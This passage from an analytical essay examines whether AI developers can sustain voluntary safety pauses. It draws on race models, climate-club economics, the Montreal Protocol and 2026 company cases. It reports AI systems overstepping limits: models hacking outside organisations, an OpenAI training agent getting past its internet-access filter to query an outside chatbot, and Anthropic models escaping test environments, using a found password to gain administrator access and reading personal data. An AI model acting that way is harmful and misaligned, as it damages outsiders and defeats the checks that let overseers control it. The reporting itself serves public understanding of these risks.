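With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.9, in arbitrary units, racing is worth 0.345. Pausing is worth 0.400 at the threshold and 0.354 at a distance of 0.05, so the companies would rather pause in both cases. At a distance of 0.1, pausing is worth only 0.322, so they would rather race. Their preference switches at a distance of about 0.062.

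The numbers aren't based on real companies, but the pattern matters for voluntary frameworks. In the model, the companies have the strongest incentive to pause while capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety. If they take too long to agree, neither may want to stop, even though the danger has grown.

Being close to the threshold is not enough by itself. With a constant risk, Fudenberg and Koh's results give two cutoffs:

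- If *λ* is below (1−*g*)(*α*−*β*), which is 0.5 in the example, the companies cannot sustain joint pacing.
- If *λ* is above (1−*g*)*α*, which is 1 in the example, pacing is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not.
- Between the two, pacing and racing are both equilibria.

The example is another coordination game, because its risk of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs. The companies could sustain a pact to pace together by agreeing that both will race forever if either breaks away. They would not need a court to enforce this agreement, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

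A company that slows down alone may still end up worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader slows to a safe speed while its rival keeps racing, then resumes the race when the rival catches up. This strategy is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than racing from the start. The loss is small, but a company that only maximises profit would not accept it.

When pacing succeeds, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. A company that signed a pact to protect its lead might therefore find the pact's main benefit hard to accept, because it gives up that lead in exchange for a safer market that it then shares equally.

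Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the constant-risk example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a risk of 0.9 now rules out a permanent race. This gives companies a selfish reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can also use. But if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing may remain an equilibrium even when safety research is very fast. Patience also tends to favour pacing when risk grows with distance, because a patient company gives more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

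### When states have unequal chances

A government may value victory for military reasons as well as commercial ones, and it may start well ahead of its rival or well behind. Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would choose to hold back from developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. Their preprint, which has not been through peer review, uses four variables:

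- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of a safe victory. If *C* is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

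Each state either races, with a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe, or pauses, which is slower but completely safe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *s* the 85% chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. A state does at least as well by pausing when its rival pauses if

$$C\geq\frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)(1-P)-1$$

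and it pauses even when its rival races if

$$C\geq\frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P)-1$$

The table gives these thresholds for some examples. In the last two rows, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| State | *W* | *σ* | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
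| Two equal states, smaller prize | 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Two equal states, less predictable race | 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| Leader | 1 | 0.1 | At any cost | *C* above 1.4 |
| Laggard | 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues model two equal states in a winner-takes-all race. At a cost of 1, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. At a cost of 5, each would pause if it expected the other to, which it calls Trust. At a cost of 10, both pause whatever they expect the other to do, which it calls Safe Harmony.

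The fourth possibility, Subversion, arises when the states are unequal. At a cost of 2 in the last two rows, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard races whatever the leader does, because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. The leader's example therefore does not make the laggard any more willing to pause. Sharing the benefits would help more, because reducing *W* lowers the laggard's thresholds too.

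The paper's word "moratorium" is somewhat misleading. When both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, and always safely. This is closer to careful pacing than to a ban, and it makes mutual restraint look more attractive than an agreement that might leave both states without the technology. The term "technological uncertainty" has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes a head start or a burst of speed less decisive.

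They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that the danger has become a mainstream concern, but a government can sign a declaration about AI risk without believing that a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing the race. In the model, two evenly matched states pause only if they hold that stronger belief.

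### How much depends on the assumptions

The human experiment and both models have only two players, while a voluntary framework may need many more. According to Roussel and colleagues, the work of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that extra players make restraint harder. They also make trust harder to sustain. In the 60% version of the experiment, holding back is the best choice only if a player is at least 68% sure that its rival will be safe. Suppose six companies sign a pact, and a single breach hurts the others as much as a racing rival does in the two-player game. If each company thinks that every other member has an independent 90% chance of complying, it should expect all five to comply with a probability of 59%, so holding back is no longer its best choice.

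A pact that could survive one or two breaches would need less trust. How many members it would need is a separate problem. Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five language models and found that the number of players had no consistent effect on how often the models played Unsafe. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so little can be concluded about the effect of the number of players alone.

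The players also have to agree about the danger. In the experiment everyone sees the risk on a screen, and Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same known cost *C*. Suppose two equal states are in the winner-takes-all race, but one believes that *C* is 3 and the other that it is 1. The sceptical state races whatever its rival does. The worried state would have paused with a partner that shared its view, but it would pause alone only if *C* reached 8.9, so it races too. Evidence that raises a sceptical rival's estimate of the risk could therefore do more for a pact than a larger reward for joining.

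The threat to resume racing deters a company from speeding up only if it expects its rivals to notice. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that learn about each other's progress only after a delay, when a new model is deployed. In the constant-risk example with *λ* at 0.9, joint pacing can be sustained only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. With a longer delay, a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, so revealing hidden progress sooner makes cheating less profitable. If the risk is above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained with any delay.

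This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that knowing more about a rival's progress increases the danger, probably because developers in their model choose a level of safety only once. Such a developer can learn that it needs to cut corners to win, but it can't use what it learns to respond to a broken promise later. In a continuing relationship, a developer can do both. Transparency may therefore be more useful after companies have agreed to hold back than before.

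The most doubtful assumption is that a developer suffers fully from the harm it causes. In the experiment, a setback destroys everything the winner has earned, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends both companies' profits forever. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies would be more willing to pace if they also cared about losses to society. By the same reasoning, companies would be less willing if a disaster cost them only part of their profits.

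Under the experiment's payoffs, if a setback costs the winner only a fraction *f* of its earnings, racing against a safe rival yields 121.6(1−*fp*), and mutual safety is stable only when *fp* is at least 0.515. When *p* is 60%, this means a setback must cost the winner at least 86% of its earnings. If it would lose only half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and a pact would need outside enforcement. Legal liability could increase the share of the loss that a company bears, but only up to what the company can pay.

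Restraint is therefore easiest to explain when a disaster would destroy the developer too. It is harder to explain when the disaster would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to other people but leave the developer in business, like the botnet attack that Amodei fears. In that case, two companies might both keep racing even if they agreed about the danger and each could see everything the other did.

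## Network effects and the point at which holdouts join

A framework that offered its members something valuable could give companies a reason to slow down even if they did not fear a catastrophe. This would work especially well if membership became more valuable as more companies joined.

### How a growing benefit creates a tipping point

Telephones are the classic example of a network effect. The first subscriber has nobody to call, but each new subscriber makes a telephone more useful to the others. The economist Jeffrey Rohlfs showed in 1974 that a service like this can fail if it starts with too few users, even if everyone would want it once it was popular.

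Social behaviour can follow a similar pattern. Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, trace the idea of tipping to Thomas Schelling's 1971 work on segregation, in which people choose a neighbourhood partly by how many people like themselves already live there. Mark Granovetter and others modelled each person as having a threshold, the number of people who must adopt a behaviour before that person will.

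An AI developer can have a threshold too. Suppose it joins a framework when

$$a+bx\geq c$$

*x* is the share of capable developers that have already joined, *a* is the benefit of joining a framework with no other members, *b* is how much that benefit grows as the others join, and *c* is the cost of the duties. In the table, *a* = 1 and *b* = 6.

| Developer | Joins if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties cost 4 | 1 + 6*x* ≥ 4 | Joins at 50% membership |
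| Duties cost 4, and staying out earns a lead worth 4*x* | 1 + 2*x* ≥ 4 | Never joins |
| The same, but members impose a cost of 3*x* on outsiders | 1 + 5*x* ≥ 4 | Joins at 60% |
| Duties cost 9, with no lead from staying out | 1 + 6*x* ≥ 9 | Never joins |
| The same, but members impose a cost of 3*x* on outsiders | 1 + 9*x* ≥ 9 | Joins at about 89% |

A developer that keeps racing gains a bigger lead as more of its rivals join and slow down. In this example, the lead cancels two-thirds of the network effect, and the developer stays out even when everyone else has joined.

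A penalty on outsiders can bring in one reluctant developer but may not bring in two. Suppose there are ten developers and the duties cost two of them 9 each. The other eight are only 80% of the total, so the penalty is too weak to make either holdout join first. If both joined on the same day, each would have nine fellow members and would want to stay. The last few holdouts may therefore have to negotiate with one another as well as with the members.

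Getting started is difficult for a different reason, which is that the first developers to join do so at a loss. Among ten developers whose duties cost 4, the first to join loses 3, and if a second follows, each of them loses 2.4. If six join on the same day, they all break even immediately. Penalties hardly help at this stage, because a single member can impose a cost of only 0.3. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* describes a model with a similar result, in which the best policy is to reward cooperation while it is rare and switch to punishment once enough players cooperate.

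Only benefits that outsiders miss count in this calculation. These can include access to a large market and an audit that every member country accepts. A lower risk of catastrophe mostly does not count, because holdouts benefit from it too.

### Why treaties tend to stay small or shallow

States have the same difficulty, because nobody can force a country to join a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled agreements that no outside authority could enforce and found that they could achieve little more than countries acting alone when many countries shared the resource.

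Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox. Suppose each ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage, shared equally among ten identical countries. A country acting alone would set a carbon price of $2.50 a ton, its own share of the damage. Two countries acting for their joint benefit would charge $5, and all ten would charge $25. Each new member therefore makes the treaty more demanding and increases what a member can save by leaving.

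If the cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the cut, as Nordhaus assumes, a country gains by leaving a treaty with *m* members when

$$\frac{m^2-1}{2}>2(m-1)$$

The left side of the inequality is the cost a country saves by leaving the treaty, and the right side is the extra climate damage it suffers, measured in the same units. A member gains by leaving whenever *m* is more than 3, so only treaties with two or three members are stable. If the ten countries form pairs, their average carbon price is one-fifth of the efficient level.

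An AI safety pact could unravel in the same way. Ten developers that fully accounted for the danger they posed to one another would agree to a longer delay than two would, so each would have more to gain by leaving.

Negotiators can attract more members by asking for less. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that countries can still free ride in a treaty that everyone joins, by each doing too little. Bourany (2024) finds a similar trade-off in a model of climate clubs, where a wider club requires a lower carbon tax. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an AI accord will change their behavior.

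### Looking for a country that can tip the rest

Heal and Kunreuther are more optimistic. They look for a tipping set, a group of countries whose joining would make it worthwhile for all the others to follow. They show that a treaty has one if it meets three conditions:

- Joining costs less as more countries join.
- Staying out has a cost, which either stays the same or rises with membership.
- Once enough countries are in, staying out costs the remaining ones more than joining.

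Heal and Kunreuther give unleaded petrol as one example. The United States moved first, found a replacement for lead and worked out how to modify engines. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars in America, so they had to build the new engines anyway. Other countries then only had to adapt their refineries. Italian refineries did this several years before Italy formally adopted unleaded fuel, because many German tourists arrived in cars that needed it. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that nobody has formally studied how little the change cost Italy.

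Some AI safety work has similar economics. Once one developer has built a good test for dangerous capabilities, others can use it for much less than it cost to create. But a developer that waits 60 days before using a new model in its research loses those 60 days no matter how many other companies have already waited.

Another of their examples shows how much can depend on one reluctant country. Ten countries are deciding whether to join a treaty. Country *i* gets 0.91*i* if it stays out, and one unit for every other member if it joins. If country 10 joins, country 1 joins too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0.91. Country 2 then joins to get 2 instead of 1.82, and so on until every country is in. If country 10 then leaves, the others leave in reverse order.

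Heal and Kunreuther describe universal membership as stable in this example, but by their own numbers country 10 gets 9 inside and 9.1 outside, so the others would have to keep rewarding or penalising it to keep it in. An AI framework would have the same problem if the developer with the most to gain from being outside were also the one whose decision mattered most to the rest.

They think climate policy plausibly meets their conditions, partly because a country loses less competitiveness when its rivals bear the same costs. An AI developer should likewise lose less by slowing down when its rivals do too. But this is not enough to make it join if it could gain an even bigger lead by being the only one still racing.

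### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus's solution is to penalize countries that stay out. Members of his climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. He simulated 15 regions of the world with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a ton, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them.

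In one of his examples, the other high-income countries have joined and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without tariffs, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion better off, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses and gain $36.7 billion from charging the remaining outsiders the tariff. The last country to join would have no outsiders left to charge, so it would join only to avoid the tariff.

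The club fails when it asks for too much. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions would rather pay the tariff, and some stay out even when the tariff is 10%. In an AI club, a penalty that persuaded developers to accept audits might be far too weak to make them accept a long pause.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and he wants countries to amend trade law to prohibit retaliation. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, had warned that more severe punishments are usually less credible, and that trade restrictions could start a trade war. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated a complete embargo instead of a tariff. The embargo stabilised some agreements, but in other cases it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

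The choice of founders also matters. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* estimates that a climate club could achieve between 33% and 68% of the ideal cut in carbon emissions, depending on whether the EU starts it alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. Carbon border taxes that aren't designed to punish non-members would achieve only 3.4%.

A club could also offer easier terms to some members. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024), second-tier countries face tariffs unless they charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's carbon price. This gives first-tier countries a reason to raise their price, because the second tier will partly match the increase. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give some developing countries until 2055 to reach net-zero emissions but make no allowance for the largest emitters. An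 AI club could similarly ask small developers to wait 20 days when the leaders wait 60, though a small developer with a dangerous model would have to wait the full 60.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best example of trade measures bringing in holdouts. It covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. According to the OECD, scientists suggested in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone, and the United States banned them as propellants in non-essential aerosols in 1978. The British Antarctic Survey presented evidence of the ozone hole shortly after countries began signing a general convention on the problem in 1985. Two years later, 23 countries agreed in Montreal to halve their consumption of CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. Heal and Kunreuther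 report that the treaty had 196 members by August 2010.

The treaty took effect in 1989 and made it costly to stay out. Its original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. A non-member therefore lost more of its market each time another country joined, as in the simple model with a growing penalty.

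Members had a selfish reason to carry out the threat. If they had cut their own production but kept importing CFCs, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty. An import ban prevented this, so it protected the members' own cuts as well as punishing outsiders.

Barrett says the members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. When Russia, already a member, threatened to break the rules, the others implicitly threatened to restrict its trade too, and that also worked. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions, concludes that they helped significantly to attract signatories, but also describes non-compliance and illegal trade in CFCs.

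The treaty also offered rewards. Developing countries got easier initial limits, and in 1990 rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' costs of complying. By July 2007 they had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund for this. Barrett thinks the payments helped make the threat of sanctions fair, since some poor countries might otherwise have had to pay for a policy they did not want.

Negotiators had also planned to ban imports of goods that were made using CFCs but did not contain them, but they dropped the idea because experts found it unworkable. An AI club would have the same difficulty. Its members could refuse to buy a non-member's model, but they could not easily tell whether a foreign company had used that model to write software or design a drug.

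The Montreal Protocol succeeded in large part because conditions were favourable. Ozone depletion harmed every country, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. DuPont, the world's largest producer, had developed a technology that made it profitable to give them up. A frontier AI developer has no such replacement to sell during a pause. The closest equivalent would be a safer model that customers preferred, but a developer would probably sell that without a treaty.

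### Members that do not change their behaviour

Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 6% below their 1990 level during 2008–2012. Barrett reports that in 2005 its emissions were 30% above that target, and that its government had given up on meeting it. Under the treaty, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30% of it. But each country had to approve its own next target, so Canada could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty.

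The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar problem. The industry's trade association launched it in 1988, after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common environmental and safety codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies.

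Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to allow for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% between 1988 and 2001. This was a large difference, since pollution at all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year. Members probably had little reason to do better, because they could all benefit from the programme's reputation and it did not require outside certification until 2005.

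Barrett argues that a penalty large enough to deter countries from leaving a treaty should also deter them from cheating, because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider. Canada's experience with the Kyoto Protocol fits this argument, because the protocol had no effective penalty for either. But the argument assumes that other members can detect cheating. A secret training run is much harder to detect than a formal withdrawal, so an AI framework could keep all its members and still fail to constrain them.

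### What an AI club could withhold

An AI club would need something that outsiders want and members can withhold. Advanced chips are the strongest candidate because few companies can make them. Members could also close outsiders' cloud computing accounts. But smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres already weaken American export controls, and would weaken a club's penalties too.

Models are harder to withhold. A company can refuse to serve its closed models to outsiders, but many outsiders would lose little because they could use Chinese open-weight models that come close to the best American ones on some tests. Members could also withhold their safety research, but they want outsiders' models to be safe too.

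Governments can also restrict who sells AI in their countries. This would put pressure on a developer that needs foreign customers, but not much on a military programme or a company that sells mainly at home.

Some of these penalties would hurt the members that impose them. In Nordhaus's model, members profit from their tariffs, but a chip company loses a customer whenever it refuses to sell. American AI developers gain when their Chinese rivals have fewer chips, so chip companies and AI developers in the same club would probably disagree about how severe its penalties should be.

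China, the most important holdout, may also prepare to do without the chips a club could offer. Beijing already discourages the use of Nvidia's H200. It might value access to newer chips more, but the better China's own chips become, the less it would lose if a club cut off its access.

### AI clubs in 2025 and 2026

Governments offer AI benefits through some arrangements and ask for safety duties through others, but they have not yet made the benefits depend on the duties. The American export programme, for example, has no safety conditions. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, is mainly meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI does include safety duties, but a country loses nothing by ignoring it.

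Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would combine the two by making access to chips depend on meeting its standards. This is close to Nordhaus's design, and it would probably work best on countries that want American chips and cannot make their own.

Few of those countries could build a dangerous system soon, so their membership would add little directly to coverage. But some could make it harder for others to stay outside. If Malaysia, Singapore and other large chip importers joined and checked who was using their data centres, a Chinese developer would lose some of its alternative sources of computing power. In Heal and Kunreuther's terms, these countries could belong to a tipping set even without a frontier developer of their own.

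Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect such partial cooperation. They think governments will insist on independence where it matters most to them, for example over computing infrastructure and training data, but will cooperate within blocs when it brings real economic benefits. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that if every country has different rules, companies can exploit the gaps between them, but strictly enforcing each set of rules would divide the market. A club of like-minded countries with harmonised rules reduces both problems, though it does not bring in a rival with different interests.

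### Whether one market's rules can spread

A large market's rules can sometimes spread abroad without other governments adopting them. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple adopted them worldwide, presumably because one design was cheaper than two. This is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues think it is unlikely to happen with European AI regulation in the short to medium term. They note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some of their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

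Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer $8 billion a year if it applied to all its models, and the developer earns $5 billion a year in the EU. It would rather leave the EU than comply. If other countries where it earns another $4 billion adopted the same rule, it would rather comply everywhere than lose all those markets. But if it could satisfy the rule by releasing its models three months late in those countries alone, at a cost of $1 billion, it would do that instead.

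Rules about a finished product are unlikely to spread when a company can easily make a separate version for the regulated market. Rules about training are harder to confine to one market, because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If the EU admitted only models whose developers had paused for a risk assessment during training, a developer would have to pause, delaying the model in every market, or keep it out of Europe. Training rules therefore have a better chance of spreading, but only among developers that need the European market. A Chinese company with few European customers could ignore them and lose little revenue.

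## What has happened to companies that bound themselves first

Since 2023, many AI companies have accepted safety duties that no law required, and in 2026 two of the leading ones interrupted their own training. If early adopters suffer competitively, these companies should have lost customers, staff or market position, or dropped their duties to avoid such losses. They faced harder conditions than companies in a full voluntary framework would, because nobody offered them cheaper insurance or more chips in return.

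### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test their models' security, share information about risks and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. Others joined later, bringing the total to 16.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, because a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to publish how.

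After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the signatories whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI and Amazon talked about working with the new administration. Keeping the commitments probably took little extra effort, since FedScoop notes that they did not bind companies to specific goals and that many covered work the companies were likely to be doing already.

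Companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four more joined later. Each committed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks. It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the second commitment, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them.

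The White House Accord has since taken over the role of the 2023 commitments. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, whether or not they signed in Seoul. Part of the Seoul promise has therefore become law, though that part didn't require anyone to slow down.

### The pledge that competition reversed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, originally went further than the White House commitments. The company promised to stop training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards they required.

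Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. If its competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to at least match them.

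Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause is the best evidence that competition can lead a company to abandon a duty it set itself, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It had not announced any pause under the old pledge, so the prospect of falling behind seems to have been enough to change its policy. Its argument that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe may be sincere, but every careful developer could make the same argument, and then none of them would pause.

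Anthropic took a similar position in a June report on AI systems that help build their successors. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company would pause only if frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

Other developers had already addressed rivals' behavior in their policies. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and says they protect society only if all relevant developers provide similar protection.

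A conditional promise can be stronger than it looks, since copying the rival was the only stable strategy in the 90% version of the race game. But players in that game could see every move, while an AI company often has to guess what safeguards its rivals use. If it guesses wrong, it might relax its own rules, and its competitors could then cite that change as a reason to relax theirs. If every company's policy is conditional in this way, all of them could end up only as strict as the least strict one.

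### Four months without Mythos

In the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it began holding back Claude Mythos from general release. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The software blog Tech Trenches, a persistent critic of Anthropic, quotes the post. In his November essay, Amodei claimed more broadly that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

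Anthropic probably recovered some of the cost by giving selected partners early access. Fortune (2026) reported that the arrangement brought Anthropic closer to some of the largest companies in business technology, and Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, called it "pretty great brand-building".

CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports figures from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The company sold $11.6 billion worth of services from April to June, compared with $787 million a year earlier, and made its first operating profit. It might have sold more if it had released Mythos in February. But a company can evidently hold back its best model for four months and still grow almost fifteenfold in a year, at least when its other models are good enough.

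OpenAI later did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported in September that the company would restrict the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The optimists would predict that a rival would adopt a practice Anthropic had tried without obvious damage. But OpenAI had its own reasons. It had concluded that Astra crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold in its policy, and OpenAI's agents had hacked an outside company in July.

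The restriction on Mythos also failed to keep everyone out, despite what Anthropic gave up to delay the release. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI stops and starts

By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. The three break-ins by Google's models happened in May, but Google disclosed them only after the *Wall Street Journal* inquired. Of the four companies, OpenAI stopped the most work in response to the hacks.

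OpenAI's first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

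The next pause was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

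OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted or how much it set the company back. It complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. To help create a common measure, it decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

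Some independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim. Its rivals kept releasing models while it paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although it restricted access at first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would stay so at least until OpenAI released its next generation. If he is right, shelving the model may have lost OpenAI the lead for several months. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the shelved model would have been better.

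These pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than they appear, because a company whose agents have just attacked outsiders may stop out of self-interest, fearing lawsuits, investigations and another embarrassing incident. OpenAI's conduct suggests that a frontier developer will accept some competitive loss after an accident, but it doesn't show whether the developer would do so when nothing had gone wrong.

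### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic's postponement of pretraining from November to January may be a better test, because Amodei says no incident caused it. The company will postpone the run again if its safety work is not ready.

Anthropic had its own incidents that year. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of its models escaped their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. One model, faced with an impossible task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to someone else's system and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments. This experience may have influenced the later delay, even if it did not directly cause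 it.

Besides delaying the release, Anthropic diverted staff and resources to safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so the latest move affects roughly 2% of them, though presumably a larger share of the people who build models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

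Even so, no outsider can confirm that Anthropic lost six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run start. Readers raised the same doubt under a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its time and chips for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

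The prospectus is the strongest evidence that the delay is real. Published on 26 October, it already said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. A false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something. But the prospectus gives theft of model weights as the reason, while the November essay also mentions alignment. An ordinary company might protect valuable property from theft without any interest in catastrophic risk.

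A related problem arose in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from that month, observes that outsiders would have had difficulty distinguishing this suspension from a voluntary pause, since the models were unavailable either way. It asks who would have the authority to stop the next model, and whether anyone would notice if they used it. A rival deciding whether to copy Anthropic has the same difficulty, and may refuse to match a six-week delay if it suspects the delay is only a gap in the release schedule.

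### What investors and customers did

Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the delay. They were up about 7% at the opening, according to Nolan, and closed at $106.45, a gain of $14.57 or 15.9%, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It would be easy to conclude that investors reward restraint, but there are several other explanations:

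- The delay was not news, because the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier.
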